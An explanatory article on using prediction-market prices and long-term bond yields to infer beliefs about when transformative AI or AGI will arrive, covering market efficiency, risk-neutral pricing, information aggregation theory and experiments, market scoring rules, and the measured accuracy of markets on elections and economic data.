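# Prediction markets and financial markets as measures of belief about transformative technology

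## How a price can carry a belief

In a prediction market, people trade event contracts, which pay a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Traders have bought and sold these contracts on elections, inflation figures, box-office takings and wars, and in recent years on milestones in artificial intelligence. Prices in older financial markets also depend partly on what buyers expect to happen. The price of a thirty-year government bond, for example, depends partly on what they expect of the next thirty years. Economists and forecasters have therefore used both kinds of market to estimate how likely investors think it is that AI will transform the economy, and how soon.

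Much depends on how transformative AI is defined. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from an informal definition that Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave in 2016. He defined it as AI with at least as profound an effect on the human trajectory as the agricultural or industrial revolution. To model it economically, they divide it into two cases. Aligned transformative AI, which acts in line with human values, pushes growth in world output above 30% a year. Unaligned AI causes human extinction. They treat the 30% threshold as a rough approximation. An economy growing at that rate doubles in under three years, compared with more than twenty-three years at 3%. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, set no threshold and require only a large and sustained effect on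 living standards, whether through consumption or existential risk.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The leading laboratories have sometimes defined it more strictly, as AI at or above human level on all tasks. AGI describes what a system can do, while transformative AI describes its effect on the world, and either could come without the other. An AI that lacks some human abilities might still transform the economy, which is why Karnofsky wanted the more inclusive term. And an AI that matches people on most tasks might leave growth far below 30% if the remaining tasks slow everything else down. A timeline is a probability distribution over the date of arrival of either one, so a date is hard to use without the definition behind it.

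### Reading thirty cents as thirty percent

Suppose a contract pays one dollar if some event happens by the end of the year, and it trades at 30 cents. Someone who puts the chance at 40% expects the contract to pay 40 cents on average, so they expect to make 10 cents by buying it, while someone who puts the chance at 20% expects to make 10 cents by selling it. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, until the two balance. The marginal investor is the trader whose willingness to buy or sell a little more sets the price at that point. If that trader cares only about average winnings, a price of 30 cents means they put the chance at about 30%.

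The user guide for Polymarket, one of the large exchanges for these contracts, has a heading that reads "Prices Are Probabilities". Users set the prices through their offers. When one user offers 60 cents for a Yes share and another offers 40 cents for a No share, the exchange turns the combined dollar into one share of each kind. The site displays the midpoint between the highest price any buyer is offering and the lowest price any seller will take. If the best bid is 34 cents and the best ask is 40, it displays 37%, although nobody can trade at 37 cents immediately. If the gap is wider than ten cents, the site instead shows the price of the last trade, which may be old. The displayed figure is therefore more trustworthy in a liquid market, where people can trade a lot without moving the price much.

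Contracts can be designed to reveal more than a single probability. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) describes the main types. If a contract pays in proportion to some number, such as a candidate's share of the vote, its price reflects the mean forecast of that number. An even-money bet on whether the number will exceed a cutoff, with traders bidding on the cutoff, gives the median. A set of yes-or-no contracts with different cutoffs gives nearly the full distribution. Similarly, contracts on whether an event will happen by 2028, by 2030 and by 2035 show when traders expect it to happen.

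A price equals a probability exactly only under demanding conditions. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026), a study of inflation contracts on the exchange Kalshi, lists risk neutrality (traders care only about average winnings), common priors (they start from the same beliefs), competitive trading, no fees and enough liquidity. Real prices are distorted by fees, stale quotes and compensation for risk. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) adds a discount for having money locked up until the contract pays. For a heavily traded contract that settles next month, most of these distortions amount to a few cents. Correcting for them would still not show why the marginal investor's belief matters.

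### Why a price might know more than a trader

The classic answer comes from *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), in which the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning. He thought planners were wrong to describe the economic problem as a calculation from known data, because nobody has the data. The relevant knowledge is scattered among separate people in incomplete and often contradictory fragments. For example, a shipper knows which tramp steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which opportunities are open this week. No office can collect such knowledge, because it goes out of date quickly and does not fit into statistics.

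Hayek used the tin market as an example. Suppose someone finds a new use for tin, or a source of supply disappears. The few people who know about it buy more or sell less, and the price rises. Users of tin everywhere then economize, suppliers of substitutes find more customers, and the effect spreads to the substitutes for those substitutes. Almost none of these people know what happened, and they do not need to. Hayek compared the price system to a telecommunications system in which each producer watches a few pointers.

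Hayek was writing about the use of resources and did not claim that prices are good forecasts, but his argument extends naturally to forecasting. If a trader who knows a little about an election can profit by buying a contract on it, that knowledge moves the price, which anyone can read. Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe a case from the summer of 2003, when the betting exchange TradeSports listed a contract on whether John Poindexter, an official at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, would be out of his job by the end of August. Early trading put the chance at about 40%. Around lunchtime on July 31, reports began to cite Pentagon insiders who knew of a coming resignation, and within minutes the price jumped to around 80, hours before the news was widely known. The price fell back towards 50 during August because the resignation date remained unclear, and closed at 96 on August 12, when Poindexter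 submitted a resignation letter suggesting August 29 as the date.

In the tin example, a buyer can act on the price without knowing whether demand rose or a mine closed. Hayek counted that as a virtue of the system, but it is a defect for someone who wants to learn about the world from the price, because different causes can produce the same movement.

Financial economists turned the general idea into a testable claim, the efficient market hypothesis. *Efficient Capital Markets* (Fama, 1970) states it as the claim that prices at any time "fully reflect" available information, so nobody can expect to beat the market by trading on that information. Competition is supposed to bring this about. An essay from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business explains that traders who see a signal of high future value buy until the price has risen enough to match the signal. According to Wolfers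 and Zitzewitz, not every trader has to be rational, as long as rational traders make the marginal trade.

Fama sorted the tests by the information they consider. The weak form of the hypothesis covers only past prices, and if it holds, nobody can profit from studying charts. The semi-strong form adds all obviously public information, such as earnings announcements or the published test scores of a new AI model. The strong form adds private information, so even an employee who has seen what an unreleased model can do could not expect to profit from that knowledge. Fama found no important evidence against the weak and semi-strong forms and limited evidence against the strong form. He also called the whole hypothesis extreme and said nobody should expect it to be literally true.

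Most of the evidence for market efficiency comes from short horizons, which matters for anyone trying to infer beliefs about a distant technology from prices. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Understanding Asset Prices* (2013), the background paper for the Nobel prize that Fama shared with Lars Peter Hansen and Robert Shiller, reports that share prices are next to impossible to predict over days or weeks. Over several years, however, it finds the market as a whole quite predictable, tending to fall after prices have been high relative to earnings and to rise after they have been low. This pattern may reflect investors' mistakes or changes in the return they demand for bearing risk. Telling these explanations apart is difficult because, as Fama himself stressed, a researcher needs a theory of normal returns to show that returns were abnormal. When the test fails, either the market was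 inefficient or the theory was wrong, and researchers can rarely tell which from the data alone.

Efficiency also doesn't guarantee accuracy. The price in a perfectly efficient market can imply a 5% chance of something that then happens, provided nobody had information that justified a higher figure.

### What a dollar is worth when the event happens

Even in an efficient market without fees, a price need not equal a probability, because a dollar can be worth more in one future than in another.

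Insurance is a familiar example. *Market-Based Probabilities* (Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues, 2015), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, observes that a household may pay a lot to insure against a flood it considers highly unlikely. It does so because money is scarce after a flood and each dollar helps more, not because it misjudges the odds.

With two possible outcomes, and leaving time aside, the price of a one-dollar event contract is

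price = (p × m1) / (p × m1 + (1 − p) × m0)

where p is the probability of the event, m1 is the value of an extra dollar if the event happens, and m0 is its value if it does not. Suppose a flood has a 10% chance and a dollar is worth three times as much after a flood as otherwise, so that m1 is 3 and m0 is 1. A claim to a dollar after a flood then has a weight of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, and a claim to a dollar if there is no flood has a weight of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Someone who holds both claims gets a dollar whatever happens, so together they must cost a dollar. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.2, gives prices of 25 cents and 75 cents. A reader who took the first price for a probability would think the flood two and a half times as likely as it is.

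The formula is easier to use in terms of odds. The odds implied by the price equal the true odds multiplied by m1/m0. Here the true odds are 1 to 9 and the multiplier is 3, so the price implies odds of 1 to 3. If a dollar is worth the same whether or not the event happens, the multiplier is 1 and the price equals the probability. If a dollar is worth less when the event happens, the price falls below the probability. This is the concern with a contract on an event that might make everyone very rich or kill everyone.

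The price alone is not enough to recover p, because it also depends on m1/m0. A price of 25 cents is consistent with a 25% chance if money is equally valuable in both outcomes, but it is also consistent with the flood example. Anyone who infers a probability from a price is therefore making an assumption about m1/m0, even if they don't mention it.

For many contracts, assuming that the ratio is 1 does little harm. Wolfers and Zitzewitz defend the assumption by arguing that people usually stake small sums on events that have little to do with their future wealth. Who wins an Oscar, for example, does not change what a dollar buys. They add in a footnote that the defence fails when the event is correlated with the value traders place on additional wealth. Few events, if any, fit that description better than transformative AI.

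Feldman and colleagues treat the distortion as an advantage. They call the weighted figure a market-based probability (finance texts say "risk-neutral probability") and argue that policymakers should use it instead of a statistical forecast, because it gives more weight to the outcomes in which households most need resources. Critics object that such figures forecast poorly, and Feldman and colleagues reply that the figures are not meant for forecasting. That reply is fair for a central bank deciding how to weigh the costs of a policy, but it doesn't help someone who wants a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

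The stochastic discount factor generalizes m1 and m0. It is the value today of a dollar paid only in a given future situation, divided by that situation's probability. The price of any asset is the sum, over all possible situations, of probability × discount factor × payoff. The discount factor reflects both the wait for the dollar and how much people need it in that situation, and the same set of factors applies to every asset. A share that pays well mainly in good times, when people already have plenty, sells for less than its average payoff would suggest, while fire insurance sells for more because it pays when people need the money. An asset that pays one dollar in every situation has a price equal to the average discount factor, so people who study the factor tend to look at safe government bonds.

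Economists disagree about where the factor comes from. In the standard theory it depends on consumption, because people today put a lower value on an extra dollar in situations where they expect to be richer. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a rival school, behavioral finance, that gives psychology a larger role. If investors are too optimistic, a researcher who assumes that their probabilities are correct will mistake the optimism for an unusual discount factor. When people can trade claims on every possible situation, prices determine a single set of factors, but *Historical Developments in Probability Measures for Asset Pricing* (2026) lists AI among the risks that investors can hedge only partly, and for those risks several sets fit the observed prices equally well. According to the same survey, event contracts should help, because each new one puts a price on a situation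 that previously had none.

### Bonds, yields and inflation

A bond is a promise of fixed payments. Its yield is the annual return to a buyer who pays today's price and holds the bond until the last payment. The simplest kind, a zero-coupon bond, makes a single payment. If that payment is one dollar after h years, the bond's price in dollars is 1/(1 + yield)^h. A dollar due in thirty years costs about 55 cents at a yield of 2% and about 41 cents at 3%, so a rise of one percentage point, or 100 basis points, lowers the bond's price by about a quarter.

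A bond's price and yield always move in opposite directions because the payments are fixed and only the price can adjust. The St. Louis Fed's *Why Do Bond Prices and Interest Rates Move in Opposite Directions?* (2023) gives the example of two five-year US Treasury notes. One bought in May 2020 paid 0.34% a year, and one bought three years later paid 3.58%. Buyers in 2023 would buy the older note only at a discount, which raised their return to about the new rate.

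These are nominal rates, which are not adjusted for inflation. The real interest rate, which subtracts expected inflation, is more relevant to beliefs about growth, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. Expected inflation is hard to observe, but Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, or TIPS, largely avoid this problem. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)*, the government sells them for terms of 5, 10 or 30 years, and the principal rises and falls with consumer prices while the interest rate stays fixed. If prices rise by 3%, a principal of $1,000 becomes $1,030, and a fixed rate of 2% then pays $20.60 a year instead of $20. At maturity, the holder receives the adjusted principal or the original, whichever is greater. Because the payments keep pace with prices, the yield on TIPS is already a real interest rate.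 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish note in an earlier essay on the same subject as their paper that this measure is imperfect, because risk premia, limited liquidity and the way governments structure such bonds all affect the yield.

### Asking a question and inferring an answer

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive come from several kinds of platform, and press reports often call all of them prediction markets. People bet real money on Kalshi and Polymarket. Manifold runs markets with play money, as NewsFutures and the Foresight Exchange did twenty years earlier. Metaculus users submit probabilities or ranges of dates without trading, and the site combines them into a single forecast.

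Real money gives traders a reason to gather information and to correct prices they think are wrong, but it also makes the price depend on m1 and m0 in the two-outcome formula. A Metaculus forecaster who expects to be dead or very rich in 2040 can enter the probability directly, because no payoff depends on what a dollar will be worth that year. Play-money markets avoid this problem almost as well. But neither kind of site penalizes errors financially, so its users lack the main reason Hayek's shipper had for acting on what he knew.

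All of these platforms, whatever the stakes, use written questions, and each price or forecast refers only to the terms of its question. The bond market has no such question about AI. Its buyers include pension funds, banks and foreign governments, and they trade on inflation, public debt and central-bank policy as well as on growth. A researcher who wants to know their beliefs about AI has to infer them through a model, a set of assumptions about how those beliefs would affect yields. The same yields can imply different beliefs under different models. Andrews and Farboodi find that long-term yields fell around the release of new AI models. In a standard economic model, that points to lower expected growth in consumption, or to a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. They cite other models in which the same fall is consistent with expectations of faster growth.

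Researchers accept this awkwardness because the Treasury bond market is very large and one of the most liquid in the world. A large investor who seriously expected explosive economic growth within thirty years could make or lose a lot of money there. An event contract on AGI is tied to a clearer question, but traders usually have far less money staked on it.

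## How trading pools scattered information, and when it fails

The marginal investor sets the price of an event contract, but who that is depends on everyone else's bets. A rich and confident trader buys more than a poor or doubtful one, so the price is some kind of average of what traders believe. The kind of average depends on how traders choose the size of their bets.

### What the price averages

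Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, begin with traders who have logarithmic utility, which means that a 10% loss hurts a rich trader as much as a poor one. Suppose a trader has wealth w and puts the chance of the event at q, and a contract paying one dollar costs P. If she buys x contracts, she ends up with w + x(1 − P) if the event happens and w − xP if it does not. She chooses x to maximize

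q × ln(w + x(1 − P)) + (1 − q) × ln(w − xP)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

q(1 − P) / (w + x(1 − P)) = (1 − q)P / (w − xP)

and solving for x gives her demand:

x = w(q − P) / (P(1 − P))

If x is negative, she sells. She does not trade if she agrees with the price, and her bet grows in proportion to her wealth, w, and to the gap between her belief, q, and the price, P. Every purchase is someone else's sale, so the demands must add to zero. Since P(1 − P) is the same for everyone, the sum of w(q − P) must also be zero. If all traders are equally wealthy, P is therefore the mean of their beliefs.

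For example, suppose three traders with $100 each put the chance at 20%, 30% and 70%. The market clears at 40 cents, the mean of their estimates, because the first trader sells about 83 contracts, the second sells about 42 and the third buys 125. If the third trader had $400, the price would be 55 cents, because each estimate is weighted by how much money the trader has. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that this weighting may improve the forecast if accurate traders grow richer over time. But it takes many bets with known outcomes for wealth to reflect accuracy, and a contract on the first AGI pays out only once.

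The price is much less informative about the mean if traders don't mind risk. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, gives each trader a fixed budget and assumes that they care only about average winnings. Such a trader puts the whole budget on Yes if their probability q is above the price P, and on No if it is below. At a price of 50 cents, someone who puts the chance at 51% therefore bets as much as someone with the same budget who is certain. One dollar buys 1/P Yes contracts or 1/(1 − P) No contracts, and the numbers of Yes and No contracts must match. If a share s of the money goes on Yes, then s/P = (1 − s)/(1 − P), which holds only if s = P. A price of 33 cents therefore shows that 33% of the money belongs to people who put the chance above 33%, but not how far above.

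As a result, if budgets are unrelated to beliefs, the mean belief can lie anywhere between P^2 and 2P − P^2. The mean is lowest if the optimists, who make up a fraction P of traders, are barely above P and everyone else is at zero, which gives P × P. It is highest if the optimists are certain and everyone else is just below P, which gives P + (1 − P)P. A price of 0.5 allows a mean belief of anything from 25% to 75%. Manski considers prices near zero or one very informative, and the range there is narrow in percentage points. But a price of 5 cents allows a mean of anything from 0.25% to 9.75%, and that 39-fold difference matters to someone worried about an unlikely catastrophe.

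Manski also shows that the price need not change when traders learn from it. If each trader moves their belief part of the way towards the price, they stay on the same side of it and bet as before.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz reply that Manski has described the worst case. Traders who dislike risk bet more when they disagree more with the price, so the price depends on how strongly they disagree. When Wolfers and Zitzewitz assumed that beliefs were spread evenly over ten percentage points and tried several attitudes to risk, the price was typically within one percentage point of the mean belief. They also looked at the evening before the 2004 US presidential election, when a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents and polls found that 62% of the public thought he was more likely to win. If traders' beliefs resembled the public's, the mean estimate of Bush's chance of winning was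 between 54% and 59% under every combination of assumptions they tried, including Manski's.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz's best evidence comes from a free contest in which players gave probabilities for American football games, with about 1,320 players per game. Market prices for the same games were close to the players' average but somewhat further from 50%, as their model predicts when traders are more risk-averse than logarithmic utility implies. Less risk-averse traders push prices towards 50 cents, so the direction of the error depends on how risk-averse the traders are. They find that the gap between price and average belief is largest when the price is near 0 or 1 and when beliefs are widely dispersed. A contract on AGI arriving within a couple of years could easily have both features.

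### Averaging beliefs is not the same as pooling evidence

Marginal Revolution's post *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), written during the dispute, calls Manski's paper "something of a red herring". Supporters of prediction markets argue that the price predicts the event well, which it can do without matching the average belief.

The average belief can be a poor predictor even when every trader is sensible. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each then finds independent evidence that raises their estimate to 70%. The average is 70%. But each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 7/3, so someone who had both would put the odds at 49 to 9, or about 84%. The price will reach 84 cents only if each trader works out from the other's trades that the other has evidence too.

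Traders who reason like this have to explain why someone else is willing to take the other side of a good bet.

Milgrom and Stokey's *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982) gives an example in which two traders, here called Ann and Ben, consider betting one dollar at even money. Five situations are possible. Ann and Ben agree on how likely each one is and on Ann's chance of winning in it, but they cannot always tell which one they are in.

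| Situation | How likely it is | Ann's chance of winning | What Ann knows | What Ben knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose they are in situation 3. Ann knows that it is 3 or 4, and Ben knows that it is 2 or 3. If they consider only their own evidence, each sees a two-in-three chance of winning, so both accept.

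But Ben would refuse in situation 1, because he would know that Ann had an 80% chance of winning. So if Ann knows that it is 1 or 2 and Ben is willing to bet, it must be 2, where she will probably lose, and she should refuse. By the same reasoning from the other end of the table, Ben should refuse whenever he knows that it is 4 or 5. In situation 3, Ann can therefore see that Ben will accept only if it is 3, not 4, and her chance in situation 3 is exactly even. If she dislikes risk at all, she turns the bet down.

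Milgrom and Stokey prove a general version, now known as a no-trade theorem. It applies to risk-averse people who have already made every trade that suits their needs, such as buying insurance, and who agree on how to interpret evidence. Private information gives them no reason to trade, because anyone willing to take the other side must know something.

Prices can move to reflect everyone's information without a single trade. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow’s Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021), a blog post on economic theory, objects that this result assumes every trader can calculate the equilibrium price, and so doesn't explain how the market reaches it.

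The assumption that traders interpret evidence the same way is also doubtful for AGI. Two people can read the same published test scores and disagree about what they imply, and they may bet against each other even though neither has private information. The price then averages their interpretations rather than pooling scattered evidence.

### Who pays for the research

Information also costs money to collect. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz modelled an asset whose return has two parts, one that traders can learn by paying a fee and one that nobody can learn. Traders who pay the fee buy when the news is good, which raises the price, and everyone else tries to infer the news from the price.

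If the price revealed the news perfectly, traders who had paid for the news would do no better than those who had not, so they would all stop paying. But then the price would reveal nothing, and someone could profit by paying for the news again, so the market has no equilibrium. Grossman and Stiglitz conclude that prices cannot perfectly reflect information that is costly to get.

Their way out is noise. In the model, the supply of the asset varies at random, so the uninformed traders cannot tell whether a high price reflects good news or a shortage. Someone reading Hayek's tin price has the same difficulty. Here the ambiguity is useful, since it leaves the researchers some profit. When some traders but not all of them pay for the news, the model gives

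1 − R^2 = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

where R^2 is the squared correlation between the price and the news, a is the traders' aversion to risk, c is the cost of the news, and n is the variance of the part of the return that traders can learn, divided by the variance of the part that they can't. If n is 1 and a × c is 0.1, R^2 is about 0.78. If the news costs twice as much, R^2 falls to about 0.51.

The amount of noise does not appear in the formula. More noise hides more of the news, but it also raises the reward for research and so attracts more informed traders, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly. But with no noise at all, the model has no equilibrium.

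In the model, trading volume is also hard to interpret. Volume is low both when nearly all traders are informed and when almost none are, because in either case they have similar beliefs and little reason to bet.

Both theories therefore need people who trade for reasons other than information. Some are hedgers, like a farmer who sells grain in advance and accepts a slightly worse price in return for safety. Others enjoy betting or want to back their team. Economists call these uninformed traders noise traders, and informed traders profit at their expense. Wolfers and Zitzewitz note that if fans lean towards one side, the price stays accurate only if enough other people will bet against them. Hedgers can also distort prices, as the household with flood insurance does.

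### Laboratory tests

In a laboratory market, the experimenter hands out the clues and so knows what the price would be if traders pooled everything they knew, which nobody knows in an ordinary market. The classic test is Plott and Sunder's *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets* (1983; final version 1988).

Plott and Sunder ran eleven markets with students in Chicago, California and Ahmedabad, most with twelve traders. In each period the asset's payout depended on which of three states, x, y or z, had come up. If the state was x, half of the traders learned that it was not y and the other half learned that it was not z. No trader knew the state, but any two with different clues could have worked it out together. They were allowed to communicate only by calling out offers to buy and sell.

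In one of the markets where everyone received the same payout, the asset paid 50, 240 or 490 francs (the laboratory currency), with chances of 35%, 45% and 20%. Suppose the payout is 50. Traders who know only that it is not 240 value the asset at 210, the average of 50 and 490 weighted by their chances, while those who know only that it is not 490 value it at 157. If traders consider only their own clues, the price should be 210. If they pool their clues, it should be 50. In the last five periods of this market, the average prices were 240, 240, 50, 489 and 489, and the actual payouts were 240, 240, 50, 490 and 490.

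Other markets had a single asset that paid different amounts to different people. In one, a certificate paid some traders 590 francs in state z, others 390 and the rest 110. These markets failed to pool the traders' information. Only one of eight had a price closer to the pooled-information prediction than to the prediction for traders who use only their own clues. In another, prices drifted upwards and stayed at about the same level whatever the state was.

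Plott and Sunder suspected that traders could not tell why others were buying. A high bid might come from someone with good news or from someone with a high payout. When they kept the different payouts but replaced the single asset with three, each paying in only one state, prices mostly came close to the pooled-information prediction. In one of the two three-asset markets, the asset for the true state traded near its predicted price after the first couple of periods, and the other two traded near zero.

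The market for long-term government bonds looks more like the markets that failed. A pension fund and a foreign central bank may value the same bond differently for reasons that have nothing to do with economic growth, so an observer who sees one of them buying cannot easily tell whether it has learned anything.

In *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2020) ran a preregistered replication of the successful designs with 144 students and four times as much data, and did not find the same result. They then combined the two helpful features, giving everyone the same payouts and using a separate contract for each state. Prices in these markets strongly supported the pooled-information prediction. This is encouraging because event contracts on public exchanges usually have both features. However, another version of the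 study, *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, still describes aggregation as "fragile".

In these experiments, the clues taken together settled the answer. Corgnet and colleagues cite an experiment by Page and Siemroth in which separate contracts for each state failed to pool information when the combined clues still left the outcome uncertain. That experiment may be the closer comparison for a market on AGI, because combining everything people know today would not reveal when AGI will arrive.

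### Which contracts can pool information

Some contracts can fail to pool traders' information even if every trader is rational and has plenty of time. Suppose someone flips two fair coins, and a contract pays one dollar if they match. One trader sees the first coin and another sees the second. Together they know whether the coins match, but each alone puts the chance at 50% whatever they see. The price starts at 50 cents, and neither has a reason to move it.

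Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, uses an equivalent example to introduce a general condition. He calls a contract non-separable if, for some set of starting probabilities, every trader expects it to be worth the same value v whatever they have seen, even though it is worth something else in at least one possible state. All other contracts are separable.

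Ostrovsky proves that if a contract is separable, its price approaches the value implied by everyone's pooled information as trading nears its end. This holds in every equilibrium of his model, even with a few large traders who hide what they know to profit from it later. If the contract is non-separable, then for some starting probabilities there is an equilibrium in which the price does not approach that value.

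To see why separability is enough, imagine an outsider who updates their beliefs after every trade. Those beliefs must eventually settle. If they settle while the contract's value is still in doubt, separability guarantees that at least one trader sometimes has information that the price does not reflect and could profit from it. In equilibrium nobody passes up such a profit, so the outsider's beliefs can settle only once the contract's value is no longer in doubt.

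Many ordinary contracts are separable, including any contract that pays in exactly one state and any contract whose value rises with the sum of the traders' clues. The coin contract is not separable because heads on one coin is good news if the other coin shows heads and bad news if it shows tails.

Later work found the condition less robust than it first seemed. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, point out that a small change in what traders know can make a separable contract non-separable. But traders in their model can also buy more information in every period. As it gets cheaper, nearly all contracts come to pool information, so low information costs can make up for a contract's bad design.

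Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) studied traders who have only a vague idea of the probabilities and dislike that vagueness. With such traders, even separable contracts can fail to pool information, and the opening price can affect how much is pooled. An experiment with prediction markets confirmed both findings. They are a concern for AGI contracts, because few people have precise probabilities for AGI and an arbitrary opening price might have a lasting effect.

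### Subsidizing a thin market

If a market has too few noise traders, a sponsor can take their place and lose money on purpose. In 2003 the economist Robin Hanson proposed a way to do this, called the market scoring rule. It uses an automated market maker, a program that will trade at a quoted price at any time, so a trader can change the current forecast without waiting for someone to take the other side. Once the outcome is known, the trader receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced.

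The best-known version uses a logarithmic score. A trader who moves the probability of the true outcome from p_old to p_new receives b × ln(p_new / p_old), where b is a number that the sponsor chooses. This is negative if the trader moved the forecast the wrong way. The same rule can take the form of a shop that sells shares paying one dollar each. Let q_i now stand for the number of shares that traders hold in outcome i. The program calculates

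C = b × ln(sum of exp(q_i / b))

and charges each trader the increase in C that their purchase causes. The current price of outcome i is exp(q_i / b) divided by the sum of the same expression over all outcomes, so the prices always add up to one.

If b = 100 and there are two outcomes with no shares sold yet, both prices are 0.5 and C is 100 × ln 2, or about 69.3. A trader who thinks Yes has a 60% chance buys Yes shares until the price reaches 0.6. The price is 0.6 when exp(q/100) is 1.5 times exp(0), so she needs 100 × ln 1.5, or about 40.5 shares. C is then 100 × ln 2.5, or about 91.6, so she pays about $22.30, an average of 55 cents a share. She gains about $18.20 if the event happens and loses what she paid if it doesn't. If she is right about the 60%, her expected profit is about $2.

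The sponsor's loss has a limit. Each trader's payment is measured from the previous trader's forecast, so the intermediate forecasts cancel and the sponsor's total loss depends only on the first and last forecasts. The sponsor loses the most, b × ln(n), when the market starts with n equally likely outcomes and the final forecast gives the right one a probability of 100%. With two outcomes and b = 100, that is $69.31.

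This subsidy also solves Grossman and Stiglitz's problem, because the sponsor now pays for the research. But an expected profit of $2 pays for very little research. To offer about $2,000 for the same forecast improvement, the sponsor needs b = 100,000 and must be prepared to lose about $69,300. According to Ostrovsky, firms including Ford, Best Buy and General Electric have used markets based on this rule. Such companies want answers to specific questions and can afford the subsidy.

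### Conditions for good aggregation

Taken together, the theory and the experiments suggest that a price is most likely to pool information well under these conditions:

- The contract has clear rules for resolution, the decision on whether the event happened. Otherwise traders are partly betting on how someone will read the wording.
- Informed people have enough money in the market to move the price. An expert with $100 has little effect on a crowd with $1 million.
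- Research pays, either because less informed people also trade or because a sponsor covers the cost. In bond and share markets, traders who have done the research may still find it costly or risky to correct a wrong price.
- Traders have independent evidence. A thousand people who have all read the same forecast add money to the market but very little information.
- The payoff is near. Money tied up for ten years could have earned a return elsewhere, so a small error in the price may not be worth correcting.
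- Similar contracts pay out often, so that traders can learn from their mistakes and good forecasters can build up capital. Most field evidence on accuracy comes from contracts of this kind, such as those on elections and sports.

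## How accurate prediction markets have been

Prediction markets settle thousands of contracts on elections, inflation reports and football matches, so researchers can compare their prices with what happened. Measured accuracy depends on the scoring method. In March 2025 Polymarket reported that its prices were 90.4% accurate a month before resolution. It counted a price as correct if it was above 50 cents and the contract resolved Yes, or below 50 cents and the contract resolved No. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) point out in *Whether Is Not When* that 74% of the Yes/No markets Polymarket had settled by September 2026 resolved No. Someone who answered No to every question would have been 74% accurate.

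### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, events given 80% happen about 80% of the time, and so on. The Brier score measures error instead. It is the average of

(p − y)^2

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

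Suppose three out of ten contracts pay out. One forecaster gave each contract a 30% chance. She is perfectly calibrated, and her Brier score is (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21. Another forecaster gave 60% to five of the contracts, including the three that paid out, and 0% to the other five. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his score is better, at (3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.12, because he gave the contracts that paid out a higher chance than most of those that didn't.

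Neither measure is very informative about a single contract, because unlikely events sometimes happen even when the price was right. Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions are, so a site with easy questions will look better than one with hard ones.

### Elections

Traders bet more than $1.48 billion on the US midterm elections of November 2026, according to Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026). Prices pointed to the Democratic sweep that followed, though they missed some races, including a Democratic win in South Carolina. In *Prediction markets vs. polls*, Williams (2026) found that markets largely beat late polls at picking the winners of several key races.

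Forecasting models, which combine polls with other indicators, are a tougher standard than single polls. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a New York Times analysis that found markets no better than these models for most of the race. Markets were more accurate only near election day, when the polls and models were out of date, which suggests their advantage was speed. Asterisk's *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem* reports that the FiveThirtyEight model was more accurate than Polymarket, PredictIt and Manifold in the 2022 midterms. Markets also had an uneven record abroad in 2026. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026), listed Brazil and Serbia among the year's big surprises.

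One national swing can decide dozens of close races in a midterm election, so the hundreds of races are not separate tests of a prediction market. A market will look very accurate or very inaccurate depending on whether it predicted the swing correctly.

Clinton and Huang (2025), in *Prediction Markets?*, studied more than 2,500 political markets on four exchanges during the last five weeks of the 2024 US campaign. They report that 93% of markets on PredictIt predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. The ranking is hard to interpret if the exchanges listed different questions. The evidence on efficiency is more troubling, because identical contracts traded at different prices on different exchanges, and opportunities to profit from the gaps were most common in the final two weeks, when attention was greatest. In some markets, prices that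 rose one day tended to fall the next, which suggests that traders were partly reacting to each other.

### Economic data

Prediction markets have forecast economic statistics well. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) compares Kalshi's forecasts since 2022 with the Bloomberg consensus, a survey of economists. On the day of release, Kalshi's median forecast of headline consumer price inflation missed by an average of 0.063 percentage points, against 0.081 for Bloomberg, a difference significant only at the 10% level. There was no significant difference for unemployment or for core inflation, which leaves out food and energy.

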